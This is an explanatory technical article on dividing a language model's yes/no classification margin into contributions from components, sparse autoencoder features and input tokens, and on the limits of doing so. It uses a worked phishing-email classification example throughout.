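# Attributing a language model's classification to input evidence with per-feature logit contributions, and the limits of the method

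## How a language model's classification becomes a number that can be divided up

Logit attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a language model's output by splitting a score into parts and assigning each part to something inside the model. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. When a model assigns one of two labels to a text, researchers can divide its preference for that label among internal features, each of which they take to represent a recognisable property of the text. They can then add up the shares of features that respond to similar material and make statements such as "urgent wording counted for more than the link address".

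Suppose a company uses a language model to check its incoming email. The prompt contains one email and asks the model to answer Yes or No to whether it is phishing (a fraudulent message that tries to extract passwords or money). The email claims to come from a bank, warns that the recipient's account will close within 24 hours, and links to an address that does not belong to the bank. It also greets the recipient by full name, which mass-mailed frauds often don't do. The model answers "Yes".

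### From text to a margin

Before a language model can process the email, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model used in much of the early interpretability work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). For any sequence of tokens, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as the next token in the text.

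A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total, which makes the scores add up to one:

P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing here, because the extra factor appears both above and below the line. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A logit of 14.0 for "Yes" means little on its own. The informative quantity is the gap between two logits, and for a yes/no classification that gap is the margin:

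margin = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

The margin is positive when "Yes" has a higher logit than "No", and negative when it has a lower one. It is also the natural logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No", or the log-odds, because dividing P("Yes") by P("No") cancels the softmax denominators and leaves exp(margin). If the email's logits are 14.0 for "Yes" and 12.0 for "No", the margin is 2.0 and the odds are about 7.4 to 1. Considering only these two labels, the probability of "Yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.0)), or about 88%.

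| Margin | Odds, Yes to No | Share for "Yes" between the two labels |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4.0 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Researchers probably divide the margin rather than the probability because an extra logit always adds the same amount to the margin, while its effect on the probability depends on everything else in the sum. In the table, raising the margin from 0 to 2.0 increases the share for "Yes" by 38 percentage points, but raising it from 2.0 to 4.0 adds only 10.

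The 88% compares only two tokens, "Yes" and "No", and other tokens can also receive much of the model's probability. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time, but the correct name's mean probability was only 49%. On a single sentence, a margin of 3.56 would give the correct name 97% if the two names were the only options, but other words also receive some of the probability. Similarly, a model classifying the email may be more likely to start its answer with "This message appears to be" than with "Yes" or "No". The margin between "Yes" and "No" can still be calculated, but it then compares two answers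 the model would seldom give unprompted.

A smaller complication is that several tokens can count as the same answer. "Yes" with a leading space is usually a different token from "Yes" without one, and "yes" is another. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of internal features on multiple-choice questions, averages the logits of the valid token variants of each answer letter. This is reasonable, but the margin is then a difference between mean logits, which no longer equals the log-odds of the answers' total probabilities.

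Taking a difference also removes whatever raises both labels' logits equally. The instruction to reply in one word probably raises the logits of both "Yes" and "No", and any equal part of that increase cancels out. The margin therefore explains why the model prefers "Yes" to "No", but not why it gives a one-word answer.

### The running sum inside the model

The margin is easy to divide because of how transformers work, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In the largest GPT-2 this vector is 1,600 numbers long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (48 in that model), and each layer adds its output to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. There is one such stream for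 every position in the text, and its final state is a plain sum:

final state = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Attention heads and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) are the two kinds of component that add to the stream. According to Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), attention heads move information between positions, while MLP layers process the information at a single position. The model computes its answer from the stream at the last position of the prompt, after the instruction to answer Yes or No. The suspicious link in the email is many tokens earlier, so it can affect the answer only if attention heads carry information about it forward, perhaps in several steps and with processing along the way.

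A matrix called the unembedding converts the final state into logits. It holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final state. The dot product is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The margin is then the dot product of the final state with the "Yes" vector minus the "No" vector, a difference that defines a direction. Because the final state is a sum of component outputs, the margin is the sum of each output's dot product with this direction, and each of these is that component's positive or negative contribution. For the phishing email, the embedding might contribute −0.1, the attention heads together +2.9 and the MLP layers −0.8, for a margin of 2.0.

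Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. It is "direct" because it counts only a component's effect through the final readout. A component's output also changes what later layers compute, and Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, treats this as a separate, indirect effect.

Before the unembedding, normalisation rescales the final state by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the parts are not strictly independent. In practice, researchers hold this factor fixed at its value for the input in question, so that it scales every part equally.

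### Features, sparse autoencoders, probes and ablation

A chart of attention heads and MLP layers would not tell a mail administrator much about what they want to know, such as the role of urgency and links. Single neurons, the units inside an MLP layer, are not much better, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are usually directions in the space of activations (the vectors a model computes as it runs). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. A plausible name is not enough to make a direction a feature under this definition. The idea that concepts correspond to straight directions is a hypothesis with considerable support but some clear counterexamples.

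The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training objective penalises reconstruction error, and either a further penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of active features low. Barez and colleagues report that common limits run from 32 to 150 active features per activation. The features have no labels at first, so a person or another language model looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description, such as "threats of account closure". The reconstruction is also imperfect. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which the errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Any division of the margin among SAE features must include that error in its remainder, the part that the listed contributions leave unexplained.

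A probe tests for a property that the researcher chooses in advance. To build one for phishing, a researcher would collect the model's activations on emails known to be fraudulent or legitimate and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. If the probe does well on emails outside its training set, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. The model may or may not use that information when it answers.

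Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses a feature or component. The researcher removes it, or sets it to some reference value, then runs the rest of the model again and records how the margin changes. The reference value matters. Wang and colleagues first set attention heads to zero and got noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They then replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was which but kept the grammar. For the "account closure" feature, a comparable reference might be its average activation over ordinary bank correspondence.

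### Where direct logit attribution came from

The method grew out of a 2020 blog post in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's last-layer readout to its earlier layers as well, a technique now known as the logit lens. The resulting predictions often made sense. Where a text broke off at "an aut", the intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor" before the model reached the correct "oregressive". The model's eventual answer was often already ranked near the top by the middle of the network. The post described this as a partial view, since activations may hold information that does not show up as a preference for any token.

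The logit lens is applied to the running total. Elhage and colleagues argued that this total is not the fundamental object, because it is a sum of outputs from many heads and neurons, each of which can be multiplied through to the logits separately. They worked with models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and they left out normalisation. In these models, they could show the "logit effect" of a single attention head, meaning how much it added to the score of the token that actually came next.

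Wang and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, using the difference between two candidate answers' logits as their main measure. For the heads that seemed to matter most, they took the dot product of the head's output with a name's unembedding vector and found that it correlated above 0.81 with how strongly the head attended to that name. They also found heads that consistently pushed against the right name, which a list of only the supporting heads would have missed. They had identified the heads by intervening on the model, and used the dot products to work out what those heads were doing.

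Later work applied the same arithmetic to smaller parts. An SAE feature adds its direction to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so it also contributes directly to the margin. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives an example where the margin between two tokens is +4.31 logits. The contributions add up to within 0.04 logits of that figure, and the part that no feature accounts for is only 0.09. At one layer, features related to verification and checking contribute +3.5, but other features at the same layer cancel most of it, so a bar chart of the largest positive features would be rather misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a general reference work, introduces the technique as a way to isolate a single layer or head, whereas the logit lens shows only the aggregate.

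### What to ask of a contribution chart

Charts of this kind look similar regardless of how they were made, so it helps to ask which quantity the researchers divided, what each part represents, and which cases they averaged over.

The number to be divided up could be the margin between two labels, the logit of "Yes" alone, or the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, as in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. For the same email, this choice can change how much a feature appears to contribute. A feature that raises "Yes" and "No" by one logit each has a large bar in a chart of the "Yes" logit but no bar in a chart of the margin between them.

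A bar labelled "urgent wording" depends on a dictionary of features and on someone's description of them. Most SAEs decompose the model's activations, but the one in *Sparse Readout Prism* decomposes the readout direction, so its features describe the contrast between the two tokens more than anything in the input text. A long bar also doesn't establish that the answer depended on the feature. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined a yes/no task in which a model reports whether it detects a concept that researchers have added to its activations. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" by direct logit attribution had no measurable causal effect on detection.

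Averaging also hides how a feature's contribution varies between emails. Suppose urgent wording contributes an average of +0.5 logits over 100 emails. It might add about 0.5 to each email, or it might add 5.0 to ten emails that threaten account closure and nothing to the other ninety. The bar showing the average would be the same length in both cases.

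## Writing the margin as an exact sum of contributions

### A linear text classifier

A linear classifier computes its answer as a sum, so its contributions are easy to read off. It has a weight for every word in its vocabulary. To score an email, it multiplies each word's value in that email by the word's weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the intercept:

score = intercept + sum of (value of word × weight of word)

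In logistic regression, a common classifier of this type, the score is the log-odds of one label against the other, like a language model's margin. A word's value is often its TF-IDF, which rises with how often the word occurs in the email and falls with how many emails in the collection contain it. If "suspended" has a TF-IDF of 0.3 in the phishing email and a weight of 4.0, it contributes 0.3 × 4.0 = +1.2. A word that does not occur in the email has a value of zero, so it contributes nothing.

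*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) used classifiers like this to study the explanations that the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave for its own classifications. For each text, Patil multiplied every word's TF-IDF by its logistic regression weight for the predicted class. Patil counted words with a positive product as supporting evidence and words with a negative product as contradicting evidence, then checked which of them the explanations mentioned.

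These contributions are exact for the logistic regression, but they do not necessarily describe DeepSeek-R1. Patil tested this on news articles by deleting words and having the language model classify the shortened text. Its accuracy was 84.75% without the top supporting words, 85.37% without random words and 87.68% without the top contradicting words. The first two figures differ by only 0.62 points, so the linear model's supporting words seem to influence the language model's classifications little more than random words do.

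### The same sum in a language model

A language model is far from linear in the words of the email, but its final readout is nearly linear in the features of its final state. Suppose researchers have trained a sparse autoencoder on that state, at the last position of the prompt. It rewrites the state h as

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The vector b is a constant that the autoencoder learns, and e is the reconstruction error. The product zᵢdᵢ is the feature's contribution to the reconstruction, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) puts it. Let u be the margin's direction, the "Yes" row of the unembedding matrix minus the "No" row. Without normalisation, the margin would be the dot product h·u, and substituting the sum for h would give

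margin = b·u + z₁(d₁·u) + z₂(d₂·u) + … + e·u

Normalisation complicates this slightly. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the state's entries, divides by their standard deviation s, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. Researchers can build the subtraction and the gains into u in advance, and the learned constants add a fixed number c to the margin. Only the division by s is left:

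margin = c + (b·u + z₁(d₁·u) + z₂(d₂·u) + … + e·u) / s

contribution of feature i = zᵢ × (dᵢ·u) / s

This has the same form as the linear classifier, with the activation in place of the word's value and (dᵢ·u)/s in place of its weight. Suppose s is 5.0 for the phishing email. A feature for threats of account closure has an activation of 6.0 and a dot product with u of 1.0, so it contributes 6.0 × 1.0 / 5.0 = +1.2. A feature for short deadlines has an activation of 4.0 and a dot product of 0.5, so it contributes +0.4. Together, the two urgency features contribute +1.6. However, an activation can't be checked directly against the email the way a word count can, because it is the result of everything the network has computed up to that point.

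Many autoencoders allow only non-negative activations. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses one to find the kinds of text on which language models perform differently, imposes this limit so that features are additive. The sign of a contribution then depends only on dᵢ·u, which is the same for every email, so the account-closure feature cannot directly favour "Yes" in one email and "No" in another. If the model gives such threats less weight in a genuine letter from a bank, the difference must come from how strongly the feature activates or from other features.

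The formula must also use each feature's activation at the last position, because the readout uses only that position. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* averages each feature's activation over all the tokens of a text, which is a sensible way to find out which texts activate it but would not work here. If the autoencoder belongs to an earlier layer, the sum must also include the outputs of all later layers to equal the margin.

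### The frozen normalisation scale

The contributions add up to the margin only because researchers freeze s at its value for this email. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a case study of a transformer trained on the board game Othello, explains that treating s as a constant makes LayerNorm linear without changing its output. But removing a feature would change s, which would change every other term.

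In the example, h·u is 10, s is 5 and the margin is 2.0 (taking c to be zero). Urgent wording accounts for 8 of the 10, so it contributes 8 / 5 = 1.6, and subtracting that leaves a margin of 0.4. If removing the urgency features also shrank s to 4, the recomputed margin would be 2 / 4 = 0.5, a fall of 1.5 rather than 1.6. A feature at right angles to u contributes exactly zero, but if removing it shrank s from 5 to 4, the margin would rise from 2.0 to 2.5.

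*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages. It compared each attention head's frozen-scale attribution with the head's true effect, which is the change in the correct token's logit after subtracting the head's output from the final state and recomputing the normalisation. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). It was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to use a fixed scale instead of LayerNorm.

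The error of about half applies to the logit of a single token, and the error for margins is probably smaller. The discrepancy equals the score that remains after the removal, multiplied by the relative change in scale. A single logit can be far from zero, while the margin between two plausible labels is usually only a few logits. Researchers can check the error for margins by recomputing the last normalisation, without rerunning the rest of the model.

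Some parts of a model seem to work mainly by changing the scale. In GPT-2 Medium, the same paper examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer. They have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so they contribute almost nothing to any margin. Replacing their activations with their averages still made the original model's predictions worse, but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. These neurons change s, which stretches or shrinks every margin at once, and a chart of frozen-scale contributions would not show this effect.

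Removing LayerNorm from a model makes direct contributions match direct effects. Researchers have done this for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, with only a small loss in prediction quality on filtered text. But the resulting models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.002 to 0.034.

### Biases and reconstruction error

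The terms c and b·u/s do not belong to any feature. Like the intercept of a linear classifier, they shift the margin toward one label before any feature contributions are added, although b·u/s varies a little with the scale. An analyst can list them separately or include them in the remainder.

The reconstruction error also has its own term, e·u/s. Because e is defined as whatever the features miss, the full sum is exact for any autoencoder. If an autoencoder had no active features on the phishing email, the sum would still be exact, with biases and error supplying the whole margin of 2.0. Exactness is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones, and the size of the remainder is much more informative.

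The remainder can also be large when the reconstruction is good. Autoencoder training usually penalises errors in all directions, but the margin depends on only one, and even a small error can lie along it. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports an extreme example, using a dictionary fitted to the unembedding matrix. For one Gemma-4 model, the reconstructed matrix captured about 83% of the variance in the original but gave the same top token in only 33% of cases. Results were better for six other models, where 92.6% of 8,009 reconstructed logit differences had the same sign as the true difference. In the other 7% or so, a chart without the remainder would have explained a preference for the token that the model scored lower.

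*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) cites work showing that a substantial part of the error is predictable from the original activation, so the error isn't just noise. Some of it may well be information about the email for which the dictionary has no feature. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* preserves this information when it tests features by removing them, because it subtracts only the selected zᵢdᵢ from the original state rather than replacing the whole state with its reconstruction. Any change in the output is then due to removing the selected features, not to losing e.

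### Softcaps and differences between labels

Some models alter the logits after the readout. The Gemma-4 models in *Sparse Readout Prism* replace each logit x with 30 × tanh(x/30), a "softcap" that keeps it between −30 and 30. The softcap preserves the order of the tokens, so the margin keeps its sign, but the probabilities change. It would change the phishing email's logits from 14.0 and 12.0 to about 13.07 and 11.40, shrinking the margin from 2.0 to 1.67 and the odds from 7.4 to 1 to about 5.3 to 1. *Sparse Readout Prism* leaves the Gemma models out of its main comparison because of this step. A simple alternative is to divide up the margin before the softcap and report the softcap's effect, here −0.33, on a separate line.

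With the softcap, the rule that only differences between logits matter still holds for the capped logits, which softmax receives, but not for the raw logits. Raising both of the email's raw logits by 15 leaves the raw margin at 2.0 but reduces the capped margin from 1.67 to 0.93, because the softcap curve is flatter at higher values.

In a model without a softcap, adding the same vector v to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all logits for a given input by the same amount, so every probability stays the same. But feature i's contribution to the "Yes" logit changes by zᵢ(dᵢ·v)/s, which can be any number depending on v. For example, the formatting features might add +0.5 to "Yes" and nothing to "No" before the change, and +4.5 and +4.0 after it. Their contribution to the margin is +0.5 both times, because v cancels out of u.

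A chart of contributions to the "Yes" logit alone therefore depends partly on an arbitrary offset. The offset cancels in any comparison of logits whose coefficients add up to zero, such as the margin or the "Yes" logit minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary. The latter is useful when there is no obvious rival answer.

### The phishing email in logits and probabilities

For the phishing email, suppose the researchers sort features into four groups. The urgent wording group contains the two features above. The links group contains features that respond to the web address, and the formatting group contains features that respond to things like the oversized login button. The known sender group contains features that respond to signs of an existing relationship, such as the bank's name and the greeting by full name. The remainder contains all other features, the biases and the reconstruction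 error.

| Group | Contribution to the margin | Multiplies the odds by | Share for "Yes" after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | +1.6 | 5.0 | 59.9% |
| Links | +1.1 | 3.0 | 71.1% |
| Known sender | −0.9 | 0.41 | 94.8% |
| Formatting | +0.5 | 1.6 | 81.8% |
| Remainder | −0.3 | 0.74 | 90.9% |
| All together | +2.0 | 7.4 | 88.1% (nothing subtracted) |

This splits the same margin differently from the earlier division into attention heads (+2.9), MLP layers (−0.8) and embedding (−0.1). Both are exact, because a sum can be split in many ways.

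The contributions add up in logits, and the factors in the third column multiply to give the odds, but the changes in percentage don't add up to the total change. With a margin of zero, the share for "Yes" between the two labels would be 50%, so the email as a whole raises it by 38.1 percentage points. Subtracting each group separately lowers the share by 28.2, 17.0, −6.7, 6.3 and −2.8 points (negative values are increases), which add up to 42.0.

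A feature's effect on the probability also depends on the order in which features are added. Starting from 50%, urgent wording alone would raise the probability to 83.2%, a gain of 33 points. If links and formatting had already raised it to 83.2%, urgent wording would raise it to 96.1%, a gain of only 13 points. To divide the probability among features, one has to choose an order or average over all of them, as Shapley values do.

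Contributions are much safer to report in logits than as percentages of the margin, although logits are less familiar. As percentages, urgent wording would get 80%, links 55% and known sender −45%, which add up to 100% with the other two contributions. But the percentages become absurd when the margin is close to zero. If the known-sender features contributed −2.8 instead of −0.9, the margin would be 0.1 and urgent wording would account for 1,600% of it, even though its contribution was unchanged.

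### Contributions relative to a reference value

Each figure in the table compares a feature's current activation with no activation, which is often the wrong comparison. Suppose one feature responds to the instruction in the prompt and adds +3.0 to the margin of every email. Its bar would be the longest in the chart for the phishing email, nearly twice as long as the bar for urgent wording. But it cannot explain why the model flagged this email and not another, because it adds the same amount to both. The table includes this feature in the remainder, where other terms totaling −3.3 offset it. Even a remainder of −0.3 can therefore hide large contributions.

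Measuring against an average solves this. The analyst calculates each group's mean contribution over some set of emails and subtracts it from the contribution for the email in question. The results add up to the difference between this email's margin and the average margin. With invented averages for the company's ordinary mail, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | This email | Average for ordinary mail | Difference |
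|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | +1.6 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Links | +1.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Known sender | −0.9 | −2.4 | +1.5 |
| Formatting | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Remainder | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Margin | +2.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |

The prompt feature has dropped out because it contributes +3.0 to both remainders. The known-sender group has changed from −0.9 to +1.5 and is now the largest item in favour of "Yes". The email shows some signs of a familiar sender, which lower its margin, but ordinary mail shows far more of them. Both figures are correct. The −0.9 is the group's effect on this email's margin, and the +1.5 compares that effect with the group's effect on ordinary mail.

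The choice of comparison emails matters just as much. If phishing emails that the company caught earlier averaged +2.1 for urgent wording, this email's contribution relative to them would be −0.5, because its wording is less urgent than their average. A chart labelled only "contribution of urgent wording" could therefore correctly show +1.6, +1.4 or −0.5.

The same choice arises in ablation. Replacing the prompt feature's activation with its average does not change the margin, while setting it to zero lowers the margin by about 3.0. The second result would help someone investigating why the model flags too much mail overall, or why one wording of the instruction produces more alarms than another.

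### A model built around the sum

Researchers normally fit a sparse autoencoder to a finished model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead trained a model with the decomposition built in. Their Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens rather than always predicting the next one. Between its transformer layers and its readout is a "concept module" that divides the final state into three parts:

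final state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each concept has a learned direction, and a small network gives it an activation between 0 and 1. The known concepts have human-readable descriptions from a library of more than 33,000, which an automatic annotator used to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The model learns the unknown concepts without these labels. The readout that follows is linear, so every logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. For the phishing email, the margin of 2.0 might consist of +1.5 from known concepts, +0.7 from unknown ones and −0.2 from the residual.

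Exactness alone doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. The residual is defined as the final state minus the two concept parts, so the three would add up whatever the concepts were, just as an autoencoder's reconstruction and error add up to its input. Training makes the decomposition more informative by randomly dropping parts of the residual, which discourages the model from relying on it. It also rewards the known concepts for matching their labels and penalises the unknown ones for duplicating the known ones. The model uses the concept directions in its own calculation, so they don't have to be estimated afterwards.

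A label can still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to a logit would be numerically correct, but the name would mislead anyone reading the chart. They call this concept leakage and try to limit it by sometimes replacing the model's concept activations with the true labels during training. They also do not claim to make the whole network understandable. If a concept for urgent wording contributed +1.6, the sum would not explain how the earlier layers computed its activation.

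The concept module's drawbacks seem modest. It makes up 4% of the model's parameters, and in scaling experiments the performance penalty did not grow with the amount of computation. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

The model's training also provides a natural reference value for input text, the mask token. The model was trained on text with masked tokens and learned to treat a mask as missing information, so replacing a word with a mask produces the kind of input it was trained on. Ordinary next-token models have no equivalent. According to Madsen and colleagues, these models never learned to treat an all-zero embedding or a padding token as missing information.

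### Contributions and weight of evidence

It is easy to read "urgent wording: +1.6" as a statement about how strongly urgent wording indicates phishing. Statisticians have a separate measure for that, the weight of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good worked with it alongside Alan Turing in wartime codebreaking, and later promoted it in many publications. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, it is

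weight of evidence = log( P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false) )

*Weight of Evidence* (Good, 1985) summarises the basic property of weight of evidence as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". One of its examples is a loaded die that shows a six a third of the time, compared with a sixth of the time for a fair die. Each six therefore doubles the odds that the die is loaded, a weight of about +0.69 with natural logarithms. Any other number multiplies the odds by 4/5, a weight of about −0.22.

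People confuse weights of evidence with contributions to a margin, partly because both use log-odds. But a weight of evidence depends on how often something occurs in phishing and legitimate email, and is the same whichever model classifies the email. Suppose urgent wording occurs in 60% of the phishing emails the company receives and 30% of the legitimate ones. It then doubles the odds of phishing, for a weight of 0.7. Links that don't match the supposed sender occur in 50% of phishing emails and 2% of legitimate ones, which multiplies the odds by 25, for a weight of 3.2. The model's contributions were +1.6 for the urgent wording and +1.1 for the link. On these figures, the model appears to rely too much on urgency and too little on the link.

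The two quantities also add up for different reasons. Contributions always add up, because the readout is linear. Weights of evidence obey a more demanding rule, which Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, writes as

W(E₁ and E₂) = W(E₁) + W(E₂ given E₁)

The second term is the weight of the new evidence given the first piece. It equals the new evidence's own weight if the two pieces are independent among phishing emails and among legitimate ones. *Naive Bayes*, a chapter of course notes from McGill University, illustrates this kind of independence with spam. In an unlabelled email, a spelling error makes text in capitals more likely, because both are common in spam. If the email is already known to be spam and the features are independent in this sense, the spelling error doesn't change the chance of capitals.

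Real emails often violate this assumption. Suppose the legitimate emails with mismatched links come mostly from marketing services, which also often use urgent wording. Among urgent emails, mismatched links might then occur in 50% of the phishing emails and 5% of the legitimate ones. The link now multiplies the odds by 10 instead of 25, and its weight falls from 3.2 to 2.3. Good notes that a second piece of evidence has zero weight if it merely repeats the first. A language model has no such safeguard against counting the same evidence twice. Two features that respond to the same sentence can each contribute to the margin, and the sum includes both contributions.

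However, a mismatch between a contribution and a weight of evidence may not be a mistake by the model. Even logistic regression doesn't usually assign each word its own weight of evidence. It learns all its weights together so that correlated features don't "double count" (O'Connor, 2020, *Logistic Regression Classifiers*). If two words always occur together and have a joint weight of 1.0, the classifier can give them 0.5 each, or 1.0 and 0, and make the same predictions. To judge whether the phishing model overreacts to urgency, an analyst would have to consider urgency together with the cues correlated with it.

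In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use weight of evidence to explain classifiers. They divide the input into groups and calculate each group's weight given the groups before it. The total is exact without assuming independence, but the individual weights depend on the order of the groups. Their method also separates the evidence from the prior log-odds, which are the log-odds of phishing before anyone looks at the email. If 1% of the company's mail is phishing, the prior log-odds are −4.6, so a final margin of 2.0 requires 6.6 logits of evidence. In a test set that is half phishing, the prior log-odds are 0, so 2.0 logits would be enough. The machine learning practitioners in their user study mostly managed to use the explanations, but some struggled with the idea of prior probabilities.

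A model's own figures may not match the real frequencies. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) makes this point about classifiers that calculate likelihoods from a statistical model of the data. Their log-ratio counts as a weight of evidence only if it is calibrated. The company could check whether the margin is calibrated by collecting emails that score close to 2.0 and counting how many are phishing. If it is, about 88% of them should be. Even a calibrated margin would not show whether +1.6 for urgent wording and +1.1 for links is a reasonable split, because many other splits would produce the same total.

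## Tracing contributions back to the input text

The chart for the phishing email gives urgent wording +1.6 logits, but it doesn't show which words in the email produced that figure. The account-closure feature is a state of the model at the last position of the prompt, many tokens after the sentence about closing the account. Its label comes from passages in other texts that activated it. In this email it might be responding to the threat, to the subject line, or partly to the instruction, which mentions phishing.

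Analysts therefore need a second step, which divides either the margin or one feature's activation among the input tokens. For example, it might split the account-closure feature's activation of 6.0 into 3.5 from "your account will close", 1.5 from "within 24 hours" and 1.0 from everything else. Each unit of activation adds 0.2 logits to the margin, so the feature's contribution of +1.2 splits into +0.7, +0.3 and +0.2. Attention and MLP layers are not linear, so there are several defensible ways to split the 6.0, and they can give very different answers.

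### Linear decompositions with the network's choices frozen

Two papers from 2023 made the network linear for one input at a time by freezing its non-linear parts, much as direct logit attribution freezes the normalisation scale. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, carry a separate vector for every input token through every layer, plus one more vector for the model's biases. In the attention heads, these vectors combine using the attention weights that the model computed for the full text. In the MLP layers, a tangent line at each neuron's actual input replaces the activation function. The slope of the line multiplies the token vectors, and its intercept goes to the bias vector. At the end, the logits are exactly

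logits = z′₁ + z′₂ + … + z′ₙ + b

where z′ₖ holds the logits that come from token k and b holds everything that belongs to no token. Token k's contribution to the margin is then the "Yes" entry of z′ₖ minus the "No" entry. Oh and Schuler also define an importance measure, the fall in the log-probability of the next token after subtracting z′ₖ from the logits. In a model with 125 million parameters, it correlated only weakly with attention weights and with the size of gradients, two common stand-ins for importance.

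The sum is exact for the email as written, but it doesn't predict the result for a different email. Subtracting the vector for "click" leaves every attention weight as it was with the word present. If "click" caused a head to attend to the link, the method credits the link with what the head carried forward and gives "click" no credit for its effect on attention.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, start from the direct logit contributions of the attention layers, which they divide by the position that each layer read from. By the middle of the network, the state at one position is a mixture of many input tokens, so the position is a poor guide to the source. Their method, ALTI-Logit, estimates the proportions of the mixture and multiplies them in:

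contribution of token k = sum over layers and positions of (position's update to the margin × token k's share of that position)

In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to a prediction. The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. They tested the method on sentences in which a grammatical rule determines the relevant word, such as the subject that decides between "has" and "have". ALTI-Logit ranked that word higher than gradient and word-removal methods did, especially when the word was far from the verb. However, the test measures agreement with grammar, and a model could reach the right verb in some other way. The method also doesn't divide the MLP layers' direct updates among the input words, which would leave −0.8 logits unassigned for the phishing email.

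*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), a recent successor, addresses the problem of "click". It still freezes the attention weights, but it also passes credit back to the tokens that produced them. By convention, it gives equal credit to the attending position, the position attended to and the content moved between them. On the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied, components in the earliest layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. Only a comparison with matched prompts showed that this credit had little to do with the task, just as subtracting the average for ordinary mail removed the prompt feature from the phishing chart.

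### First-order attribution and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the margin m changes as an input changes. First-order attribution multiplies it by the distance between the input and its reference value:

first-order attribution of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂m/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at the actual input

Here xᵢ is the input's value and xᵢ′ is its reference value. For a token, both are embedding vectors, and the product is a dot product. For a feature, both are activations, and OpenAI has applied the method to SAE features. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every token, so this method takes far less compute than the others on long texts.

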